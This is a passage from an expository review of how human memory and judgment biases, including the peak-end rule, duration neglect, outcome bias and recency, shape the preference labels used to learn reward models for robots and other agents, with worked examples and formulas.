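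In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added bright colours and cartoon-like figures to the page announcing that the task was complete, to the final check-in page, or to both. Each change improved the overall rating, but had a smaller effect when the other was present. But making any page more pleasant would also raise the average pleasantness of the pages, and they did not decorate an ordinary page for comparison.

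### Complex, ordinary and distant episodes

Many of the experiments that established the peak-end rule used short, simple and often painful experiences. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) used a more varied one, a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer is a newly awakened android, greeted with excitement by two scientists before one kills the other and switches the android off. Forty students retold the film, and the researchers used each student's retelling to divide the film into episodes, which that student then rated. The average rating across all episodes predicted students' overall ratings better than the peak and the end did.

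People's ratings of ordinary days depart further from the peak-end rule. In *Evaluating multiepisode events*, Miron-Shatz (2009) studied 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark, using the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide a day into episodes and recall how they felt in each. According to the evidence review in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the average feeling across episodes, weighted by each episode's length, best predicted how people rated the day. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks contributed mainly when they compared the day with others. The length of a pleasant or unpleasant stretch therefore mattered, contrary to what the film and pain studies suggest. Li and colleagues also cite a study of holidays lasting from 2 to 16 days, in which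 the average over 24-hour periods best predicted remembered happiness.

Delay can change which moments affect people's ratings of an episode. Strijbosch and colleagues describe a study in which peaks and ends predicted people's ratings of a vacation one day and three weeks after it ended, but not after seven weeks. Li and colleagues explain that as people forget the details, they rely more on what they know about such events in general. Something similar may have happened within an hour in Fredrickson and Kahneman's second film study. Half of the 96 students knew in advance that they would rank the clips at the end of the session. The others ranked the puppy and the penguins higher and the waves lower, perhaps because they were judging the idea of a puppy more than the film they had watched.

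The rule also has less support for mild experiences. Mah and Bernstein (2019) concluded from experiments with children and adults that it probably has little or no effect on judgments of small, simple pleasures. Li and colleagues cite a study of meals that found clear duration neglect but minimal effects of peak or end. Their own survey of 324 hospital outpatients, who answered a median of four minutes after a consultation, does not separate the moments well. Trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with the patient's experience of the end of the visit, 0.83 with its high points and 0.84 with the rest. Patients gave all these ratings in one questionnaire, so a generally pleased patient could have scored everything highly.

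Duration neglect also has limits. An episode's length matters more when something draws attention to it, and Kahneman and colleagues expected it to matter when the episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipate.

### Snapshots and fading memories

Fredrickson and Kahneman propose that people judge an episode by recalling a few representative moments and averaging how good or bad those were. They illustrate this with the novelist Milan Kundera's remark that memory takes photographs, not films. On this account, most moments get no weight, and length has no effect because a remembered moment, like a photograph, does not record how long the episode lasted. People may still know the length, as many of the cold-water participants did, but it does not come to mind when they judge the episode as a whole.

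The account must also explain why the peak and the end would be the representative moments. In *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences*, Fredrickson (2000) suggests that the reason is what those moments mean to the person. The peak shows how bad or how enjoyable an experience can get, and the end shows that the person can get through it. This would explain why the last conversation mattered only to people who thought the acquaintance was over. It also implies that an arbitrary cut-off point, such as the last frame of a video clip, might have less influence than a real ending.

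*Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) proposes instead that the pattern comes from the limits of working memory, which holds information while someone is using it. In the study, 66 heterosexual men first rated up to 500 photographs of women for attractiveness. Later they saw sequences of four photographs, each for 1.3 seconds, and rated their overall satisfaction with each sequence. The average of the four individual ratings predicted the overall rating better than the peak and end did, although the peak and end still had some predictive power.

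For longer sequences, Lim and colleagues got better predictions from models that used only the most recent pictures. They also built a model in which each picture's influence fades as others follow, at a rate that depends on how much the viewer liked that picture. The fitted fading rates correlated with participants' scores on a working-memory test. In this model, the last pictures matter because their influence has had little time to fade, and an especially striking picture can still matter after the influence of its neighbours has faded.

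This account fits two earlier studies in which, as Lim and colleagues report, people did not follow the peak-end rule on easy tasks without distractions. It fits Fredrickson's conversations less well, because equally recent endings had different effects there. The two explanations also predict different effects of replaying a video. If endings matter because earlier moments have faded from memory, watching the clip again should reduce the ending's influence. If endings matter because they show how things turned out, that influence should remain, and Bewley and Lecue's use of looped clips would remove less of the effect than the two researchers hoped.

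### What may carry over to clips of a robot

None of these experiments used trajectory labels. Unlike a colonoscopy patient, someone comparing two three-second clips of a robot feels little while watching, answers within seconds, and judges the robot's performance rather than their own feelings.

The lack of strong feeling may not matter much, because the pattern also appears when people judge somebody else's experience. Varey and Kahneman's participants only read numbers about another person's discomfort. In an early colonoscopy sample that Kahneman and colleagues describe, the doctor and the nurse rated the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own reports. Their ratings also followed the worst and final moments and ignored the procedure's length. But both groups were still judging pain, and the numbers may have encouraged Varey and Kahneman's participants to pick out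 individual values. Lim and colleagues cite a study that found a peak-end effect when people saw numbers but not when they saw the same kind of information as a graph.

People judge clips soon after watching them, which is when peaks and endings predict judgments best, but a three-second clip may also be short enough to remember whole. The closest match in length is Lim and colleagues' study of four-picture sequences, which lasted about five seconds, and its results favoured the average. The comparison is loose because separate photographs do not form one continuous action. An attractive final picture does not change what the earlier ones meant, whereas a robot's fall at the end of a clip may change how the viewer interprets the steps before it. Outcome bias could then add to any effect of the ending.

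Comparing clips instead of rating them might give peaks more influence, as it did when people compared whole days, but it does not seem to give length much influence. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second study, even the students who knew in advance that they would rank the clips gave length little weight, with correlations of 0.06 for pleasant clips and 0.24 for unpleasant ones.

In most preference datasets, however, the two segments have the same length, so ranking them by their average is the same as ranking them by their sum. The studies in which the plain average predicts well therefore give no reason to reject the additive model for these comparisons, even though they contradict it for episodes of different lengths. The influence of peaks and endings beyond the average does count against the additive model, but that influence was small in several of the studies that measured both.

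Duration neglect could still appear within a clip. Suppose a walking robot wobbles equally badly in two three-second clips, for half a second in one and a second and a half in the other, and walks steadily at the end of both. The additive model predicts a preference for the clip with the shorter wobble. A viewer who judged only by the worst moment and the last one would have no preference.

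## Judging a decision by how it turned out

The end of a clip often shows whether an agent's choice succeeded. If a robot takes a risky shortcut and gets across, a viewer may think better of the choice than if the robot had fallen, even though the risk was the same. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on its outcome.

### Bias, hindsight and fair inference

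Under the strict test for outcome bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), the person judging must know the result and everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the odds. Otherwise, the result can be legitimate evidence about the decision. If a patient dies in surgery and we don't know the odds, we can reasonably suspect that they were poor and that the surgeon should have known. We can also use results to make similar choices in future. For example, drawing a red card from a deck of unknown composition makes red a better bet next time, though this isn't true of an ordinary deck that is reshuffled after each draw.

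*Hindsight bias* is an error about probability. People who know what happened overestimate how foreseeable it was, and they may then blame a surgeon for ignoring a danger that now seems obvious. Outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense can occur even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) reports a survey of 282 people in Britain and Germany, taken about two weeks after the 2012 Games. The better people thought the Games had gone, the more they approved of the decision, made seven years earlier, to hold them in London. The correlation was 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. People who saw a good result as foreseeable also tended to approve more, but the study found no evidence that this explained the link between perceived success and approval. The survey cannot establish causes, since people who like London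 may have praised both the Games and the decision.

The ending effects in the peak-end experiments are different from judging a decision by its outcome, because the last moments of a painful procedure can affect how people remember it even if nobody is judging a decision.

### What the experiments found

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain has a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. Each student rated two widely separated versions of the case, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Many students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, so the design probably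 understates the effect. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

The medical stories left some doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used a fair roulette wheel, and participants were told that the decision-maker knew no more than they did. They rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

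Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each participant saw only one version. Ratings of the patient's decision averaged 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 and 0.45, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. Participants may have suspected that the physician knew more than the scenario stated, so the patient's decision gives the cleaner estimate. Both effects are substantial, but they come from a single scenario. The study also had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

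Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the four groups averaged between 4.1 and 4.5. Only 44 people answered below 3, and they still rated successful decisions higher, with an effect size of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Participants answered this question after rating the decisions, so some may have been defending the ratings they had already given. Even so, many labellers would probably think an instruction to ignore luck was wrong, and those who agreed with it might fail to follow it.

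### Two robots on a ledge

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe detour or a shortcut along a narrow ledge. If it takes the ledge, it has a 90% chance of arriving early and a 10% chance of falling and destroying the parcel. If an early arrival is worth 1, a fall −20 and the detour 0, taking the ledge is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the robot should take the detour. Robots A and B both take the ledge. A crosses and B falls, and a viewer who watches clips of both prefers A's.

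Whether this label is a mistake depends on what the viewer was asked. Christiano and colleagues asked for the clip in which better things happen, and that was A's clip. The label shows outcome bias only if the viewer was supposed to say which robot made the better choice and knew that both had faced the same odds. People watching clips rarely know the odds, so they might reasonably infer that B has worse balance. Even a reasonable label can mislead, however, if the learning program treats it as a judgment of the choice.

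A reward model that scores only the choice between ledge and detour is unaffected by the comparison of A with B, because both robots made the same choice. When the ledge is compared with the detour, it wins 90% of the time if viewers always prefer an early arrival to a detour and a detour to a fall. The fitted reward for the ledge is then higher than the detour's by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the trained robot takes the ledge. Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it, because the labels record how often the ledge beat the detour and not how bad a fall is.

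A model that also takes what happens on the ledge as input can give crossing and falling separate rewards. The agent then learns from the average over both results, which is the right way to allow for luck. But error-free labels show only the order of the three results. Rewards of 1, 0 and −5, which would make the ledge worth +0.4, fit those labels as well as 1, 0 and −20. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. Error-free labels are the same whether the win is 9, when the agent should decline the gamble, or 11, when it should accept.

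Errors can supply the missing information if people make more of them when two clips are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. An early arrival worth 1 more than the detour would win about 73% of comparisons. But for a gap of 20, the formula predicts about one contrary label in 500 million, so no realistic dataset would contain enough errors to measure how bad a fall is.

Knox and colleagues tested this problem with scripted labels in small grid worlds, where a safe square gave a reward of 50 and risky squares gave one of two rewards with equal probability. When the risky rewards were 100 or −1,000, agents trained on error-free labels that compared summed rewards did badly in all ten worlds, but agents trained on noisy labels did nearly as well as possible in all ten. When the risky rewards were 1,000 or −50, the agents failed in all ten worlds with either kind of label, even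 though the risky squares were the better choice, with an average reward of 475. Judging a decision by its outcome can therefore lead to too much risk when a choice usually brings a small gain but occasionally a large loss, and to too much caution when large gains are only occasional.

More labels remove some effects of luck. If robot A happened to wave an arm before crossing, a model trained on a few clips might reward waving. Over many clips, robots that fall will have waved as often as robots that cross, and the reward for waving will shrink toward zero. Averaging also ranks two ledges correctly if they differ only in how often robots fall. In both cases, the clips must show successes and failures at their true rates. If the recordings leave out most of the falls, or the clips stop just before them, more labels won't correct the error.

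### A good final state as a forecast

Viewers may also prefer a good ending because of what it makes possible next, and this preference need not involve luck or memory. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the additive model favours the car that is about to hit the wall.

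To measure such prospects, they use the *state value* V\*(s), the total reward that the best possible policy would expect to collect from state s onward. They then propose that people prefer the segment with less *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

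Regret is lower when a trajectory ends in a good state and higher when it starts in one, because the agent could have achieved more from a good start. For gambles, the general definition uses each action's expected result instead of its actual one, so robots A and B have equal regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results, and that training and the labelling interface influence which they use.

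To test the idea, the researchers collected 1,812 labels from 50 online workers, who compared three-move segments of a delivery game. In the game, a van crossing a grid gains 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses some reward with each move. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the segment in which the van's state value had improved more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. On held-out labels, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing.

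Fitting a separate weight for each part of the formula reduced the loss to 0.55. The weights were 0.34 for summed reward, 0.32 for the value of the final state and −0.18 for the value of the starting state. The final state's value therefore counted almost as much as the reward within the segment, and the starting state's value counted about half as much as the regret model implies.

This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within a segment. Luck cannot explain the effect, because every move had a predictable result, and forgetting is unlikely to explain it, because three moves are easy to remember. But the effect may differ in size on other tasks. The participants had just learned the payoffs and practised on the same map. The researchers excluded 93 of the 143 people they recruited, for failing a comprehension test or for preferring a segment in which the van hit a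 sheep, and deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed.

Judging regret requires some idea of what the best policy would do, which viewers may not have in a complicated task. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume instead that viewers extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. In their model, a segment of L steps has the score

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k, a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat{Q}(s_L, a_L)$$

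where Q̂ is the viewer's estimate, possibly mistaken, of the discounted reward from the last step onward if the agent keeps following its present policy. A robot moving toward its goal therefore beats one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same. The forecast differs from V\* when a clumsy robot ends up near the goal. V\* is high because an ideal robot would finish from there, but Q̂ is low if the viewer expects this robot to trip.

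SP3O is a method for training a policy directly from such preferences, without a reward model. Assmus and colleagues compared it with three similar methods on simulated robots. At the longest time horizon, SP3O did best in every environment for at least one of the segment lengths they tried. They simulated all the preferences, taking each forecast from what the agent went on to do in the recorded run. The results therefore show that the method can work if people forecast this way, but they are not evidence that people do. SP3O's score also leaves out the starting state, which influenced the people who labelled the delivery game.

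### Telling the explanations apart

A viewer may prefer the clip that ends well because of outcome bias, an ending effect or a forecast, so ordinary labels cannot easily separate the three. In the delivery game, where chance played no part, the starting state had a negative weight. This suggests that viewers were judging progress rather than showing a simple ending effect, since a viewer who only gave the last moment extra weight would have no reason to rate a segment lower for starting well.

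Changes to the clips could separate the explanations, which make different predictions:

| | Gamble resolved mid-clip, then both agents returned to the same spot | Same moments reordered, with nothing to follow | Viewers know the task stops at the last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Prefer the winner's choice | No effect | Preference remains |
| Ending effect | Little or no effect | Prefer the good moment last | Preference remains or grows |
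| Forecast | No effect | No effect | Preference disappears |

For the gamble, viewers would have to see the odds and say which agent chose better. If they said only which clip was better, they could prefer the winner just because more good things happened to it. A group that never saw the result would provide the baseline that the bypass study lacked. Telling viewers that the task stops at the last frame could be especially informative. It should remove any reason to forecast, but it might strengthen an ending effect, as it did in Fredrickson's study of conversations.

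Clips in which poor decisions turn out well and sensible ones turn out badly would also help to test for outcome bias. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) used stories of this kind. In one, a student stays out late at a party two days before an important exam and passes anyway. In a clip version, one robot could run along the ledge and get across, while another takes the detour and a falling branch hits it. If viewers who knew the odds still said that the robot on the ledge had chosen better, outcome bias would be the most likely explanation.

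## Recency, peaks and endings written as formulas

A preference model can allow for recency, peaks and endings without a large network. The researcher writes down an aggregation rule G that turns a segment's step values into one score, and puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula where the sum used to be:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[G(B)-G(A)]}}$$

The step values can come from a known reward or from a network trained on labels, as in the additive model.

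### Four rules and two clips

Write r<sub>t</sub> for the value of step t in a segment of H steps. Four simple rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
G_{\text{recency}} &= \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t \\
G_{\text{last}} &= r_H \\
G_{\text{peak-end}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_p + r_H) \\
G_{\text{soft max}} &= \tfrac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_{t=1}^{H} e^{\kappa r_t}
\end{aligned}$$

Recency weights multiply a step's value by γ once for every step that follows it. If γ is 0.5, the last step counts in full, the one before it counts half, and the one before that counts a quarter. Ordinary discounting gives earlier steps more weight instead. In the peak-end score, p is the step with the most extreme value, good or bad. The soft maximum gives high values more weight and approaches the true maximum as κ grows. As κ falls toward zero, it ranks clips of equal length the same way the sum does.

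Suppose the robot in clip A works competently throughout, with step values 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. The robot in clip B idles, does something excellent, slips and recovers, with values 0, 0, 7, −1, 3.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 27% |
| Recency, γ = 0.5 | 3.875 | 4.25 | 59% |
| Last value | 2 | 3 | 73% |
| Peak-end | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| Soft maximum, κ = 1 | 3.61 | 7.02 | 97% |

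Only the sum favours A, though the recency rule would too if γ were above about 0.78. The percentages also depend on the scale of the step values. Doubling all the values would strengthen every preference in the table without reversing any, and fitting a network to labels would adjust the scale to suit the rule. Which clip a rule favours is therefore more informative than the difference between 73% and 95%.

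The peak-end score also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every step value changes no prediction under the additive model for clips of equal length, but it can change which step is the peak under the peak-end rule. A clip with values 3, 3, −8, 3, 3 has its peak at −8 and scores −2.5, so it loses to a clip that stays at 2. After the addition, its values are 13, 13, 2, 13, 13 and its peak is 13, so it scores 13 and beats the other clip, which scores 12. Anyone using this rule has to fix a neutral point or define the peak as the highest value.

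### The short-sighted labeller in B-Pref

Lee and colleagues built recency weights into one of B-Pref's scripted labellers, which they call myopic. They reasoned that people may remember the end of a clip best. The labeller sets γ to 0.9 and always picks the segment with the larger weighted sum. In the walking tasks, where segments last 50 steps, the final ten steps carry 65% of the total weight and the first 25 carry only 7%.

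Lee and colleagues did not estimate the 0.9 from human choices, and they acknowledge that their labellers may all differ from real people. They also treat recency as an error, since they score the trained agent on the unweighted true reward even though the labeller weights the steps unequally.

Recency may do only limited damage to an additive model if a program cuts segments from recordings at random points. The same kind of step then appears early in some segments and late in others, so recency mostly adds noise to the labels. The distortion becomes systematic when a step's content correlates with its position, for example if recordings always stop when the robot falls.

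Later researchers have continued to use this labeller to test robustness. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable labels, includes it among its scripted labellers. *To Go Far, Go Together* combines the labeller's recency weights with B-Pref's other imperfections. Success on such tests shows that a method tolerates this kind of recency, but doesn't show that people's labels contain it.

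### When people interrupt a robot

Interruptions are a different kind of human evidence, because when someone stops a robot depends on how their opinion of it has changed. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

Wang and Fitzgerald compared two accounts of how a person judges a robot's behaviour before interrupting it. Under steady decline, each moment looks worse than the one before. Under peak-and-drop, inspired by the peak-end rule, the behaviour looks better and better up to some moment, then worse until the person steps in. Either account turns one correction into many preferences between neighbouring moments, and a small network learns a value for each moment that fits these preferences.

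Nobody observes when the peak occurred, so the program estimates it together with the values:

1. It guesses a peak for every run and trains the network as if the guesses were right.
2. It computes the network's values over each run, smooths them, and moves the peak to the highest point that a large enough drop follows. A small penalty discourages peaks long before the interruption.
3. It repeats both steps until the peaks stop moving, for at most 20 rounds.

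Steady decline did better than peak-and-drop on both of Wang and Fitzgerald's tests. In the first, the program inferred the goal of the robot's task from the correction. The mismatch with the true goal (0 is perfect) was 0.159 for steady decline and 0.239 for peak-and-drop, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the second, the program forecast how long the person would wait before intervening. The difference was clearer here, with an average error of 0.94 seconds for steady decline and 1.11 seconds for peak-and-drop.

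This is weak evidence against the peak-end rule. The program allowed peaks only between 20% and 95% of the way to the interruption, so peak-and-drop could not take the shape of a steady decline, even where that shape fitted better. The accounts also describe how an opinion changes during a run, whereas the peak-end rule describes how people combine moments when they rate the run afterwards. Someone could watch a robot get steadily worse and still rate it by its worst and last moments.

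To test whether recent values were enough for forecasting, Wang and Fitzgerald also shrank older values before feeding them to the forecasting network. With steady decline, the average error was 1.49 seconds when each step back multiplied a value by 0.7, and 1.18 seconds with no shrinking. Earlier moments therefore helped predict interruptions, but the test does not measure how much weight people give them in an overall judgment. They did not train a robot on the learned values.

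### Training an agent on its best moment

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum, so a rule such as the maximum requires a change to the algorithm or to the rewards. Many algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which defines a state's value as the reward now plus the value of the next state. Leaving out discounting, it reads V(s) = r + V(s′). Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, replace the addition with another operation. For the maximum,

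$$V(s) = \max\big(r,\; V(s')\big)$$

so V(s) is the best single step value from that state onward. The same approach works for any rule that a program can compute one reward at a time, working back from the end. Some rules need more than one number. An average needs a running total and a count, and a peak-end score needs the peak and the last value.

The maximum is harder to handle when the value of a step is random. Suppose one step is worth 5 and the next is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The maximum is then 5 or 10, which averages 7.5, but the maximum of the two average values is 5. Tang and colleagues note that an early method confused these two quantities. Their framework tracks the whole range of possible results, but they leave a full study of random environments to future work.

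*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) changes the rewards instead. Each step's new reward is the change in the score at that step, so the rewards add up to the final score under any rule. The method also adds the information needed to compute these changes to the state. Under the maximum, clip B's rewards are 0, 0, 7, 0 and 0. Under the peak-end score, they are 0, 0, 7, −4 and 2, which add up to the score of 5. The paper proves that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected score for any policy, so any standard algorithm can be used.

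They also show why the agent needs the memory, using a task where the goal is to maximise the lower of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 by chance. The agent then chooses between a safer action and a gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is worth taking. After −1, the gamble cannot raise the minimum and might lower it, so the agent should choose the safer action.

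The choice of rule changes how agents behave. Tang and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agent trained on the discounted sum descended smoothly, while the one trained on the discounted maximum fired its engines aggressively and was more likely to land hard. The agent trained on the minimum descended cautiously. Nägele and colleagues found that penalising the craft's highest speed gave a better trade-off between speed and task reward than penalising its squared speed at every step. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) report that maximising the highest reward also helped in two goal-reaching environments.

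In all these experiments, the step rewards were known in advance. Learning rewards from people adds another problem, because people label short segments while the agent acts for a whole episode. Sums extend easily from segments to episodes, since an episode's sum is the total of its segments' sums. But if people judge 50-step clips by their best moment, the agent could aim for one excellent moment in a 1,000-step episode or one in every 50 steps, and labels on separate clips do not determine which of the two people would prefer.

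### Learning algorithms that overvalue peaks

An agent may also overvalue peaks when its reward is a plain sum. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the values of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and 0 at the others. With later rewards discounted, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peak path 12.81.

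The setting λ controls how far back the algorithm spreads credit for a reward, from one step at λ = 0 to the whole path at λ = 1. For λ between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network assigned a higher value to the peak path. Veselý and colleagues think this happens because one large reward causes a large error, and the resulting large update shifts weights that the network uses for many states. The effect disappeared when they replaced the plain training method with RMSprop, which shrinks the updates to a weight when its recent updates have been large.

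A simpler explanation may be that the network barely learned the later steps. The training loss multiplies the error at each successive step by another factor of λ, so at λ = 0.3 an error at the tenth step counts about 50,000 times less than one at the first. Over the first three steps, the peak path has the higher discounted reward, 9.0 against 5.7, so a network that had barely learned the later steps would also prefer it.

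Veselý and colleagues suggest that the human peak-end rule could have a similar origin, but one small network on one task is little evidence about people. The result is more useful as a warning that when an agent seeks out intense moments, the cause could be its learning algorithm rather than the labels or the preference model. This risk is probably lower with optimisers that adjust the size of their updates, such as the one Lee and colleagues used for their main algorithm.

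### What equal lengths hide

Lee and colleagues compare only segments of equal length, and *To Go Far, Go Together* cuts its recordings into segments of 25 steps. Any effect that depends on length alone then adds the same amount to both scores and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so researchers can't use these labels to test whether people neglect duration, however many they collect.

Clips of different lengths would distinguish between the rules. Suppose each step is worth 2, and one clip has five steps while another has three. The sum gives the longer clip a 98% chance of winning, while the average, the last value and the peak-end score all predict an even split. Viewers would need to know why one clip is shorter, since they might otherwise assume it ended early because of success or failure.

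Peak rules still depend partly on length, because a longer clip has more chances to contain an extreme moment. *Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) analyses a related effect in a model of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options and remembers only the best payoff from each. The agent chooses by a formula like Bradley-Terry's, with the remembered maxima as scores. The more often it tries an option, the higher that option's remembered maximum is likely to be, so it can get stuck choosing the worse option.

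For payoffs that follow an exponential distribution, the highest payoff after n tries is typically about the mean times the natural logarithm of n. An option with a mean of 1 therefore has a highest payoff of about 9.2 after 10,000 tries, while one with a mean of 1.5 reaches only about 3.5 after ten. Mitsokapas and Harris found that a certain amount of randomness in the choices gives the best long-run return, because it lets the agent escape the worse option.

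### The cost of assuming the wrong rule

Writing a rule as a formula adds few parameters to the additive model, and each is easy to interpret. If γ is 0.9 for one labeller and 0.6 for another, the second gives more weight to endings. If the step values are already known, a modest number of labels may be enough to estimate γ. A rule can also reduce the work of labelling. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) drew on the peak-end rule to ask people about their emotions only around predicted turning points in a recorded game, and interpolated the rest. In a study with 25 participants, this reduced mental workload without lowering annotation quality.

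When the network must also learn the step values, the wrong rule can distort them. Suppose people judge by the sum of the step values, but the model uses only the last one. The network then has to fit every label with the value of the final step. If robots often stand still after a good run, standing still gets a high value, and the agent may learn to do only that. Knox and colleagues found that rewards learned from human preferences led to better policies when the preference model was based on regret instead of summed reward.

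Keeping the sum avoids none of this risk, since the sum is also an assumption about people, and one that Bewley and Lecue made for convenience. A safer model includes it as a special case. For clips of equal length, one could fit

$$G = a \cdot \text{average} + b \cdot \text{peak} + c \cdot \text{last value}$$

and let the labels decide. If b and c come out near zero, the additive model was adequate. The average belongs in the formula because it predicts people's ratings of past episodes about as well as the peak and end do. Recency weights and the soft maximum already include the sum, at γ = 1 and as κ approaches zero.

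Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wang and Fitzgerald fitted a formula like this to people's choices between clips. Fitting one would take far fewer labels with pairs on which the rules disagree, like A and B, than with random pairs.

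## Recurrent and transformer models of human preference

A neural network can learn from labels what to carry over from earlier steps and how much each step should count, whereas a formula such as the peak-end score fixes in advance how moments combine. Early and colleagues used a recurrent network, which passes a small memory from one step to the next. Kim and colleagues used a transformer, which can use every earlier step directly.

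### A memory updated at every step

Early and colleagues borrowed their approach from *multiple instance learning*, a branch of machine learning for data in which only groups, called bags, have labels, and not their members, called instances. Here the bag is a trajectory, the instances are its steps, and the label is one number for the whole trajectory. The network has to learn what each step contributed. The simplest methods in the field ignore the order of the instances, so they would not work for a task in which a key has to come before the treasure.

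The network starts each trajectory with a memory h₀. At every step it computes a new memory from the old one and the current state and action, then computes a step reward from the new memory and the current step. The sum of these rewards is the predicted return:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

An engineer could write the update rule δ for the key task by hand, but here the program learns δ, the reward function R and the starting memory together by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and labelled returns.

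The update rule is a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, which stores the memory as a list of numbers. At each step, learned *gates* with values between 0 and 1 set how much of each old entry to keep and how much new information to add. A gate that stays near 1 can preserve an entry for a long time, which is necessary for remembering a key.

Early and colleagues compared four networks. The first has no memory and adds up rewards for single steps, as the additive model does. The second predicts only the return, from the final state of its memory. The third computes a reward from its memory at every step and adds these rewards up. The fourth does the same but also feeds the current step directly into the reward calculation through a skip connection. Without that connection, the memory has to store where the agent is now as well as what happened earlier.

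### Five tasks with known rewards

Each of the five test tasks depends on something that the state leaves out. Timer and Key are the treasure tasks described earlier. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed, so the agent's position does not show whether it is on the treasure. In Charger, every step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge that can reach 1, and each step on the treasure gives a reward equal to the current charge. Charging for longer raises the reward per step but leaves less time to collect it. One test trajectory with about the right amount of charging earned 44.2, while one that kept charging after reaching the maximum earned 30.0. The hardest task is a version of Lunar Lander in which a simulated spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

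The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted returns on trajectories kept out of training.

| Task | No memory | Return from final memory | Rewards from memory | Rewards from memory and current step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Key | 7.8 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.3 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

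The rows are not comparable, because returns vary more in some tasks than in others, and the Lunar Lander row averages only the five best runs. The differences within a row are large. In Timer, where a step on the treasure is worth 1 or −1, the typical error is about 11 (the square root of 130.8) for the network without a memory and less than 1 for the network with the skip connection. The network with the skip connection also had the most accurate step rewards in all five tasks, although in Lunar Lander they were barely better than those of the network without a memory.

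Because the memory consists of two numbers, Early and colleagues could plot it. In Timer, the memories lie along a curve in order of time and are most spread out around step 50, when the treasure changes from a penalty to a reward. In Key, the memories from before and after the pickup occupy separate regions. The network learned to encode elapsed time in Timer and whether the pickup had happened in Key, although neither was specified in training.

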